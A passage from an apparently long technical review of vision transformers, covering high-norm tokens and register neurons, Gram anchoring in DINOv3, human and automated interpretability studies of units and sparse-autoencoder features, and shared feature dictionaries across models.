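Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish high-norm tokens from attention-map artifacts, which the 2023 paper treated as the same thing. An artifact is a patch that receives far too much attention from the CLS token. In DINOv2 Large, some of these patches had ordinary norms, so a researcher who checks only the norms could conclude that a model has no artifacts when its attention maps are still misleading.

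### The case for ImageNet-1k

Whether 1.3 million images are enough depends on which DeiT-III models Baxevanakis and colleagues downloaded, and their account of the training data is inconsistent: they link DeiT-III to ImageNet-22k in the introduction and to ImageNet-1k later. Touvron and colleagues trained versions on each dataset, and Baxevanakis and colleagues do not say which they used. They also misstate DINO's training set as LVD-142M. It was ImageNet, as *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) notes.

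High-norm tokens also appeared in Swin and PVT, two other designs reportedly trained on ImageNet-1k. Both work in stages and merge neighbouring patches between stages. One PVT model with only 25 million parameters had a distinct high-norm group. But the tokens in PVT may be a different phenomenon, because a probe could read the position of every high-norm token without error, the opposite of what happens in DINOv2.

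| Model | Pre-training set | High-norm patches | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | No | Darcet and colleagues |
| MAE, ViT-L | ImageNet-1k | No visible artifacts | Darcet and colleagues |
| PVT, 25 million parameters | ImageNet-1k | Yes | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DeiT-III, ViT-S | ImageNet-1k or 22k | Long tail, no separate group | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
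| DeiT-III, ViT-B | ImageNet-22k | Yes | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | ImageNet-22k | Yes | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | LVD-142M | No | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | LVD-142M | Yes | Darcet and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B | LAION-2B | Yes | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | LVD-1689M and others | Yes | Siméoni and colleagues |

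*All models are without registers.*

The table has no confirmed result for a large, ordinary ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k with an image-level objective. No DINO model is larger than Base, and MAE's loss is not image-level. The two versions of DeiT III would fill this gap. Anyone could download both at the same size and measure their norms, which would give a nearly matched comparison without any training.

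### The neurons that create high-norm tokens

To find the mechanism behind high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, Jiang and colleagues recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and feed-forward layer, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped at the feed-forward layer of block 6, and right after that the CLS token began to concentrate its attention on single patches. The jump came from fewer than 10 neurons in that layer, which had consistently large activations on high-norm patches. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the jump came at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

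They call these "register neurons" and find them automatically, by ranking all neurons up to the layer of the jump by their average activation at high-norm positions. To test whether these neurons cause the effect, they edited each one's activations while the model was running, copying its highest activation to a chosen patch and setting it to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the CLS token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had no such effect, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' large activations.

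Jiang and colleagues add one zero-filled token to a trained model and move the register neurons' activation there, which requires no retraining. The image patches lose their high norms, and the attention maps look about as clean as those of a model trained with registers.

| LOST on VOC 2007 | DINOv2 ViT-L | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Token added afterwards | 53.8 | 30.9 |
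| Trained with registers | 56.2 | – |

The model needs these activations, but not in their original positions. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero in OpenCLIP, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. When they moved the activations to the added token instead, accuracy stayed the same.

A further experiment showed that a patch loses its own content when it becomes a high-norm token. CLIP often misclassifies an object in a photograph if someone has written a false label on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when the text was painted over (7.6%).

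Attention maps that are easier to read do not always trace objects more accurately. Jiang and colleagues turned attention maps into object masks and compared them with hand-drawn masks for 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The added token raised the average overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 for OpenCLIP and from 38.3 to 38.9 for DINOv2. The DINOv2 model trained with registers had an average overlap of 33.9, though it classified more individual pixels correctly.

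Another account is based on the network's weights. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) summarises work from 2024 that approximated each DINOv2 layer by a single matrix and related the direction of the high-norm tokens to the direction in which that matrix produces its largest outputs. Both accounts describe how a trained network produces high-norm tokens, but neither explains why training leads the network to produce them.

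Jiang and colleagues looked for register neurons in CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, all trained on at least 142 million images, and left other models to future work. Nobody appears to have since published a search in a model trained only on ImageNet. Their method cannot run on DINO, because it starts from the positions of high-norm tokens and DINO has none. It could run on an ImageNet-trained DeiT III if that model has such tokens. Finding a handful of similar neurons there would be good evidence that the mechanism does not depend on web-scale data.

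### Patch features that worsen during long training

In early tests without registers, the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model also developed high-norm patches in the sky and other plain areas. The patches disappeared when Siméoni and colleagues added four registers. The model's scores after 150,000 training steps hardly changed, going from 86.4% to 86.6% on ImageNet and from 53.2 to 53.0 on the segmentation test ADE20k. DINOv3 had a separate problem that is easy to confuse with high-norm tokens.

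Even with registers and stable norms, the patch features got worse as training went on. ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation performance, which depends on the patch tokens, declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Siméoni and colleagues illustrate the change by mapping one chosen patch's similarity to all the others. At 200,000 steps, the similar patches formed a smooth region around the chosen patch. By 600,000, many unrelated patches had become similar too. The patch tokens also grew more like the CLS token, so they held less information specific to their location.

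A late checkpoint of this run has worse patch maps than DINO, despite training on over a thousand times as many images. The larger dataset alone doesn't explain this, because the same model had good patch maps earlier in training on the same collection. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the decline to the image-level loss gradually outweighing the patch-level one.

Training length and data are not completely separate here. After 200,000 steps of 4,096 images each, the model had processed about 820 million images, roughly half the number in LVD-1689M. Repeated web images are therefore unlikely to have started the decline, and the model continued to see new images as training went on. A run of the same length on a smaller collection would show whether the new images contributed to the decline.

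The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint as a reference. Let $X_S$ hold the patch vectors of the current model for one image, one per row and each scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold those of the earlier checkpoint. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each matrix product contains the similarity of every pair of patches, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two products. If all patch vectors rotate together, the similarities stay the same and the loss is zero. The model can therefore keep changing its features as long as it preserves the similarities between patches.

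Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The ADE20k score rose from 50.3 to 53.6 with a checkpoint from step 200,000 as the reference, and to 55.7 when the reference model received images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. A reference from step one million gave worse results because its patch features had already deteriorated. The quick recovery on the same dataset is further evidence that the data did not prevent the model from learning good patch features.

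The same decline seems to occur with very different images. *HERO* (2026) describes a model for microscope images of tissue that was anchored in the same way, to a checkpoint from before its patch features began to degrade. How much anchoring helps may depend on the model. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), anchoring to a DINO checkpoint made a ViT-B much better at matching the same point across two views. In a ViT-L, it mainly made each patch's appearance easier to read from the deep layers and did not consistently improve matching.

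In DINOv3, a few values in each token's vector also become extremely large, in every patch and every image, and they grow with depth and training time. Removing them from the finished model makes little difference, so they probably carry almost no information. Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the final layer normalisation, which shrinks them, before using the output. For earlier layers, which the final normalisation does not always suit, they suggest other ways of rescaling.

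With its patch features repaired, DINOv3 outperforms DINO at object discovery, the task where DINOv2 had failed. Siméoni and colleagues tested several models with TokenCut, which resembles LOST but finds the object by splitting the patches into two groups. On VOC 2007, the small DINO model scored 61.1%, DINOv2 with registers 55.6% and DINOv3 66.1%. Web-DINO, another attempt to scale the method to 7 billion parameters, scored 26.1%.

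## Whether people can understand the units and features

An attention map can show which parts of an image a model attends to, but not what it responds to there. To find out, researchers collect the images that most strongly activate a unit (a single neuron or channel) or a feature (a direction in a layer's activations) and look for what they have in common. Three studies have compared models in this way, and none found that units or features were easier to understand overall in models trained on hundreds of millions of images. However, none of the studies varied only the training data, and the first two used a test that people can partly pass without understanding the unit.

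### Why more data might help

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, set out an argument for this hope before testing it:

1. Models trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's.
2. They may do so because they rely on features that people also use.
3. A model that relies on such features should be easier for people to understand.

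Larger models may also have units that are easier to understand. A small network may have to use one unit for several unrelated features, which researchers call superposition. A larger network has room for a separate unit for each feature, so the images that activate a unit should have more in common.

The evidence for the first step comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 90 people altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred or noisy photographs, for a fifth of a second each. The participants chose one of 16 categories for each picture, and 52 models classified the same pictures. Because several people saw every picture, the researchers could check whether people and models failed on the same pictures.

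Two observers who are usually right will agree often by chance, so the comparison uses a measure called error consistency:

$$\text{error consistency} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If both are right 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they agree on 84%, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

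Models trained on ten to a thousand times more data often made errors more like people's, but only on some of the 17 sets of pictures. Most models still made errors similar to each other's and different from people's. Accuracy on the altered pictures improved more clearly. Vision transformers trained on 14 million images did better than those trained on one million, and the best of them, a ViT-L, was more accurate than the human participants on average. The models with the most data also differed in their training methods, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of data, but they reasonably support the first step.

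Another measure of human likeness is shape bias. Researchers make pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and count how often a model classifies them by shape. People do so 96% of the time and most models only 20 to 30%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) reported 87% for a version of ViT-22B, the highest figure recorded at the time. The team trained ViT-22B on about 4 billion labelled images from an extended JFT collection. It was also by far the largest vision transformer then, and they trained no version of it on less data, so the effect of the number of images cannot be separated from that of the number of parameters.

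The second step of the argument is weaker, because a model can behave like people in one respect and very unlike them in another. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet to withstand tiny changes designed to fool them. Networks given stronger training of this kind had a higher shape bias, even though they saw no extra images. But these networks coped worse with ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. A human-like shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the same features as people.

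### Nine models in a forced-choice task

Zimmermann and colleagues directly tested whether people can understand units. One side of the screen showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Two new images, one from each extreme, appeared in the middle, and participants had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

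The study covered 767 units from nine models, with 30 people judging each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model did better than GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that was almost ten years old. Computer-generated images designed to activate a unit strongly were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with them. The team did not test the vision transformers this way because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them.

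Two comparisons are relevant to data scale, one between two ResNet-50 models and one between two ViT-B models. In each, one model was trained on ImageNet and the other was a CLIP model, trained on 400 million LAION images according to the paper. Neither comparison showed a practically meaningful difference in interpretability. But the CLIP models also had a different training objective, so the additional images could have improved interpretability while the objective reduced it, or the reverse.

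The study could also easily have missed a modest effect, such as a larger dataset raising the score by three or four percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units per model to detect a difference of 10 points, which they considered large enough to matter.

In both CLIP models, people understood units in later layers much better than units in early ones, a trend that averages over a whole model hide. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed this trend only weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large-scale pre-training may make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder. Caption training could equally be the reason, since it trains the last layers to match the words people use.

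The study also tested the second and third steps of the argument together, by checking whether models that behave more like people have more understandable units. Across the nine models, a model's position in the human-likeness ranking by Geirhos and colleagues did not predict its score. The argument therefore seems to fail somewhere between human-like decisions and understandable units, though with only nine models and such similar scores, the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

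Even the 80% scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the two images in the middle came from the extremes of a unit's activation. The team repeated the test on the two ResNet-50 models with slightly less extreme images in the middle, from the 99th percentile of activations. Performance dropped sharply, even for the CLIP model trained on 400 million images, although the examples on either side still came from the extremes. The participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly but could not predict its behaviour on more typical ones.

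### An automated score for 835 models

Human experiments are too expensive to run on thousands of units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to human judgements. For each of the two middle images $q$, they calculate

$$\Delta(q) = \text{average similarity to the strong examples} - \text{average similarity to the weak examples}$$

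The estimated chance of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $q^+$ is the image that activates the unit more, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The score's correlation with the human results was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given random variation in the human answers. The score also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard in a new experiment with 236 participants.

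Average scores for 835 models ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation of −0.5 to −0.6). The best-understood units were about equally clear in all models, and the models differed mainly in how many of their units were nearly impossible to understand. The models had different training datasets, but the paper doesn't break down the results by dataset size, and all the models were trained at least partly on ImageNet.

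In that study, the models' scores generally rose with depth through most of the network, then dropped in the last tenth. The tendency for later layers to be clearer is therefore not unique to CLIP or to web-scale data, although CLIP may show it more strongly.

The other comes from a ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 100 passes. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. Longer training can make units harder to understand even when the data stays the same. Web-scale models usually process far more images during training, so a low score for one of them may be due to longer training rather than the variety of its images.

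### Passing the test without understanding the unit

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, pointed out that the weak examples in the forced-choice task can reveal the answer. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the two middle images also shows corn, a participant can correctly choose the other image without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the nine strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

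| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the room for improvement | 57% | 57% |

*The first two rows are from Colin and colleagues. The last two are calculated from them. The paper gives the second difference as 27 points.*

ViT-B/32 scores higher than ResNet-50 after the new baseline is subtracted, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on the correction method, because ResNet-50 started from a higher baseline and had less room to improve. Dividing each difference by the distance between the baseline and 100% gives about 57% for both models. The control experiment therefore shows that ResNet-50's original three-point lead means little, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

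The same uncertainty applies to the 2023 conclusion about data. Nobody has measured the baseline for the CLIP models, and baselines can differ by six points, so the finding of "no difference between the models" applies only to raw scores. Relative to baseline, CLIP models with the same raw scores as their ImageNet counterparts would have an advantage if their baseline is lower, or a disadvantage if it is higher. The sharp drop on less extreme images is less affected because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

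The automated score probably has the same flaw, because it also counts similarity to the weak examples. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix of their 2024 paper that people can solve the task from either set of examples. The score's close agreement with the human results does not rule out the flaw, because people could use the same shortcut. Running the automated score with uninformative examples would give a baseline for all 835 models without recruiting participants.

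### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks with no weak examples. They also used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single neurons. SAEs are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of directions, each meant to represent one property. Using these features avoids penalising a model because its neurons mix several properties.

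The study compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, and the other four were Base-size versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. For each model, the study took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three features that contributed most to classifying that image. This gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per model.

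Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, heatmaps showing where it responds in each one, and one computer-generated image. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the second, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

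Scoring a click requires a map of where the feature really responds. Colin and colleagues made it with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the response changes. Let $p$ be the share of the map with lower values than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the share with lower values than the map's average. The localizability score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

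A click on the strongest spot scores 1 and a click on a spot of average strength scores 0.5. If 70% of the map is weaker than average and 91% is weaker than the clicked spot, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.85.

Descriptions were scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured by a CLIP model, between a description and the parts of the photographs where the feature responds most. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity, measured by a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

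| Model | Localizability | Localizability with other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

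*Results from Colin and colleagues, with localizability multiplied by 100.*

The supervised ViT-B did better than all four web-scale models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident with DINOv2 but worst at predicting where its features respond. Researchers may therefore overestimate how well they understand DINOv2's features if they judge them by how clear they seem.

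The size of the supervised models' lead in the pointing task depends heavily on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps made with a different method, HSIC, the supervised ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the supervised ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored clearly lower than the supervised ViT-B. The evidence of a gap is therefore good for DINOv2 and SigLIP but rather thin for DINOv3 and CLIP.

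The results for descriptions are more consistent. Colin and colleagues repeated the plausibility scoring with six other image-text models, and the supervised ViT-B beat every web-scale model each time. Among the web-scale models, CLIP ranked first when CLIP itself did the scoring, but it scored well below DINOv2 and DINOv3 when BLIP did.

The SAEs do not seem to explain the gap either. They reconstructed SigLIP's activations best, yet SigLIP was among the hardest models to understand. For CLIP and DINOv3, a second SAE trained from a different random start recovered only about half of the first one's features. Counting only the features that both SAEs found changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still scored highest.

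### Focused features

What best predicted a model's scores was how focused its features were. Some features respond to one small part of a photograph, such as a turtle's shell, while others respond weakly across much of it. To measure this, Colin and colleagues used the Hoyer index. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, it is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

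where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all pixels are equally active and 1 when only one is active. In a map of 16 pixels, four equally active ones give (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 0.67, and nine give 0.33.

Across the six models, this index correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The paper presents these as rank correlations, but six models without ties cannot produce a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.99, so at least some may be ordinary correlations. Either way, the supervised models had more focused features, and people understood those models better.

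The scoring rule does not create this result, because it puts focused features at a disadvantage. A random click scores 0.5 on average only if half of the heatmap lies below its mean. In a focused heatmap, most of the area lies below the mean, so random clicks score less than 0.5.

The Hoyer index measures how few pixels are active but not whether they are close together. To check closeness, Colin and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps compress, because grouped activity compresses better than scattered activity. Compressibility was significantly related only to agreement between descriptions, so "focused" here mainly means that a feature responds to a small total area.

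Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship in 2023 and found none. In their convolutional networks, units with concentrated activation were no easier to understand than others. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the 2023 analysis compared units within each model, while the 2026 analysis compared averages between models. In the forced-choice task, participants also judge only *whether* an image activates a unit, so knowing the location helps less than in the pointing task. But if focus made features easier to understand in general, the 2023 analysis should have found some effect within models. With only six models, the difference between them could be due to some other property that the supervised ViTs share.

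Colin and colleagues find DINOv3 the most encouraging case. They note that its training explicitly promotes local features, presumably through Gram anchoring, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's. But DINOv3's features were hardly easier to describe, with a plausibility of 0.260 compared with 0.259 for DINOv2. Local features may make it easier for people to see where a feature responds, but not much easier to understand what it means.

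### Human likeness and accuracy in the 2026 models

The 2026 study also provides some evidence on the third step of the original argument, that human-like features are easier to understand. Colin and colleagues compared image similarities in each model with people's similarity judgments. Agreement on broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, correlated at 0.84 to 0.85 with the three measures of understanding on one dataset, but the correlations were weaker and not significant on a second. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as between two butterfly species, did not predict understanding, and neither did overlap between the parts of an image that models and people attend to.

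People may therefore find features easier to understand when a model groups things into broad categories as they do. This gives some support to the third step, but it isn't enough to support the argument for more data. Of these six models, those trained on the largest collections did not have the most understandable features, so the number of images alone does not explain why the models' broad categories were human-like.

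The paper's title refers to another finding, that how well people understand a model is unrelated to how well it performs. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for localizability and agreement and −0.60 for plausibility. None was significant, but with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The automated score gave a similar correlation, between −0.5 and −0.6, across 835 models. The two studies measured different things, but together their results fit a modest tendency for more accurate models to be harder to understand at least as well as they fit no relationship.

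### How much of the gap comes from data

Colin and colleagues conclude that "foundation-style pretraining itself" is the common factor behind the lower scores, since they appear in both self-supervised and image-text models. But the four web-scale models were also trained without class labels, unlike both baselines, so the results can't show whether larger datasets or different objectives make these models harder to understand.

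The baselines' training data are also uncertain. The paper identifies the supervised models only as coming from timm, a public library of image models that includes ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and others pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. If the study used ImageNet-21k models, the comparison provides little evidence about the ImageNet-1k models used in much of the older interpretability research.

There is no simple trend among the web-scale models either. DINOv3 learned from more than ten times as many images as DINOv2 and scored 8.6 points higher on localizability. Features therefore don't necessarily get harder to locate as the dataset grows, but the two models differ in much besides data, so this is not evidence that the extra images helped.

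Several choices in the study favour models trained on ImageNet labels. The study used ImageNet photographs both to train the SAEs and for the test, and it selected the features most useful for predicting ImageNet classes. A supervised model's last layers are trained to separate these classes, so its most important features probably often correspond to the main object, which people can easily find and name. CLIP or DINOv2 may have clear features for things that ImageNet rarely shows, such as written text or diagrams, and this procedure would miss them.

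Participants may also have clicked on the main object whenever they were unsure. Those clicks would score well for features tied to the object and badly for features of the background, even if the participant understood neither. The paper describes no control for this. Researchers could test for it with the same method that revealed the older task's weakness, by showing people uninformative examples and measuring how well their clicks score for each model.

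Finally, the study examined only the last layer, and middle layers might give a different ranking. In the 2023 results, CLIP's later layers were its easiest to interpret, so using the last layer should have helped CLIP if the same holds for SAE features. It may have put DINOv2 at a disadvantage, because nothing in DINOv2's training requires the last layer to be organised around nameable objects.

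Testing the original DINO would help separate the explanations. It comes in the same Base size and was trained on the small dataset used in older research, with an objective like DINOv2's. If people found its features about as hard to understand as DINOv2's, the training objective would be the more likely cause of the gap. If they understood them as well as the supervised ViT-B's, the larger dataset would become a more likely cause, as would the other changes between DINO and DINOv2. Researchers could test data scale more directly by running the same two tasks on the supervised models that Steiner and colleagues trained with equal computation on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k.

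## Which visual concepts the models encode

Vision transformers with equally understandable features can still encode different concepts. Researchers have found shared features for colours, shapes, textures and object parts in DINOv2, SigLIP and one ImageNet-trained model. They have also found features that seem unique to one model, such as features for converging perspective lines in DINOv2. The models' training objectives could explain these differences at least as well as the sizes of their training sets, and some differences may come from the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of the models.

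### How an SAE builds a dictionary

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, fitted an SAE to a CLIP ViT-B/16, whose own weights stayed fixed:

1. They ran the ImageNet-1k photographs through CLIP and recorded 100 million patch tokens from layer 11 of 12. Each token is a vector $x$ of 768 numbers.
2. The SAE's encoder turns each token into 24,576 numbers, one per feature: $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
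3. The decoder rebuilds the token as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the result is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one token. Many later SAEs use a stricter rule called TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

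Suppose tokens had only two numbers, and the token for a zebra on grass was (3, 4). With one feature for stripes, (1, 0), and another for grass, (0, 1), the SAE needs activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. With a single feature for striped animals on grass, (0.6, 0.8), it needs only an activation of 5. Both versions rebuild the token exactly, but the penalty is lower for the combined feature. The dictionary therefore depends on the fitting images as well as on the model. An SAE fitted to many pictures of zebras on grass may learn the combination, while one fitted to zebras in zoos and lawns without zebras would learn stripes and grass separately.

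To name an SAE feature, a researcher looks at the patches that activate it most and decides what they have in common. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues automated this step in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). A program captions the patches, and a language model proposes a name from the captions and activations of five images. A language model then uses the name to predict the feature's activation on other images, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's score.

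Stevens and colleagues also tested whether some features' names were accurate by reducing the features' activations. They decoded the result and added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changed. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, a classifier trained on CLIP's output predicted "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, a segmentation model relabelled the sand as earth or water and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. These are selected examples with no reported success rate, but they show that at least some features affect the output in the way their names imply.

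### Matching features between models

Researchers can easily compare two dictionaries for the same model by pairing the directions with the highest cosine similarity, because the directions lie in the same space. This doesn't work for dictionaries from different models, because the models' neurons don't correspond.

Researchers can instead compare when features are active. If a feature in each model responds to the same patches of the same photographs, the two probably stand for the same thing. Another option is to fit one dictionary to several models at once, as Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did. For each batch of images, their method picks one model at random and encodes its tokens into a shared list of activations $Z$. A separate decoder for each model then has to rebuild that model's tokens from $Z$:

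$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \rVert$$

Here $A^{(j)}$ holds the tokens of model $j$, and $D^{(j)}$ is that model's version of the dictionary. This rewards features that help reconstruct the tokens of all the models.

### One dictionary for three models

Thasarathan and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to fit 6,144 shared features to the last layers of three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million selected web images, SigLIP on captioned web images, and the ViT on ImageNet, though they do not specify whether this was ImageNet-1k or the larger ImageNet-21k.

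| Active in | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| All three models | Yellow, blue, curves, thin wiry objects, birds against the sky, bolts, dog faces, open animal jaws, groups of animal faces |
| DINOv2 only | Converging perspective lines, tilted views, top faces of boxes, corners, rims of domes, upward slopes |
| SigLIP only | Stars and the printed word "star", musical instruments and written notes, the letter C |

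The paper gives no such list for the ImageNet-trained ViT, so it doesn't show whether that model has features that the web-trained models lack.

To measure sharing, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature is active in each model. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activations that occur in model $i$, its firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 1 if all three models activate the feature equally often, 0.63 if two activate it equally often and the third never does, and 0 if only one activates it. More than 1,000 features were at the top of the scale, a second group clustered around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2, so most features were active in at least two models. But a high entropy doesn't prove that a feature means the same thing in all three models, because they could activate it equally often on entirely different patches.

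A second measure addresses this by counting the patches on which a feature is active in all three models. For roughly the 100 most important features, these made up more than half of the patches on which any one model activated the feature. The share fell steadily for less important features. It averaged 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP, and Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the ViT and SigLIP have more in common with each other than with DINOv2. The measure can't show this, because the number of patches on which all three models activate a given feature is the same whichever model it is compared against. A lower share only means that DINOv2 activates the feature on more patches. Counts for each pair of models would show which two have the most in common, and whether the ImageNet model really is the odd one out.

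The paper also reports that more important features tend to be more widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among features that are often active in all three models. This correlation is partly a result of how the two measures are defined. Importance depends on a feature's average activation over all patches, and sharing depends on the number of patches where all three models activate it, so both tend to be higher for features that are active often.

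How much the models appear to share also depends on the method. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) fitted a shared dictionary to a DINO-family image model and to CLIP's image and text networks. Their method adds up the three networks' scores for each feature before choosing the top $K$, so all three have to use the same features for the same input. Agreement between the networks, measured by Jaccard similarity, was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for the method of Thasarathan and colleagues. With SPARC, 84.4% of features were active in all three networks, compared with 45.3% for the other method. Both methods were applied to the same models, so neither percentage measures how many concepts the models have in common. A method that forces agreement is also poorly suited to finding concepts that only the web-trained model has.

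### Countries and car crashes in CLIP

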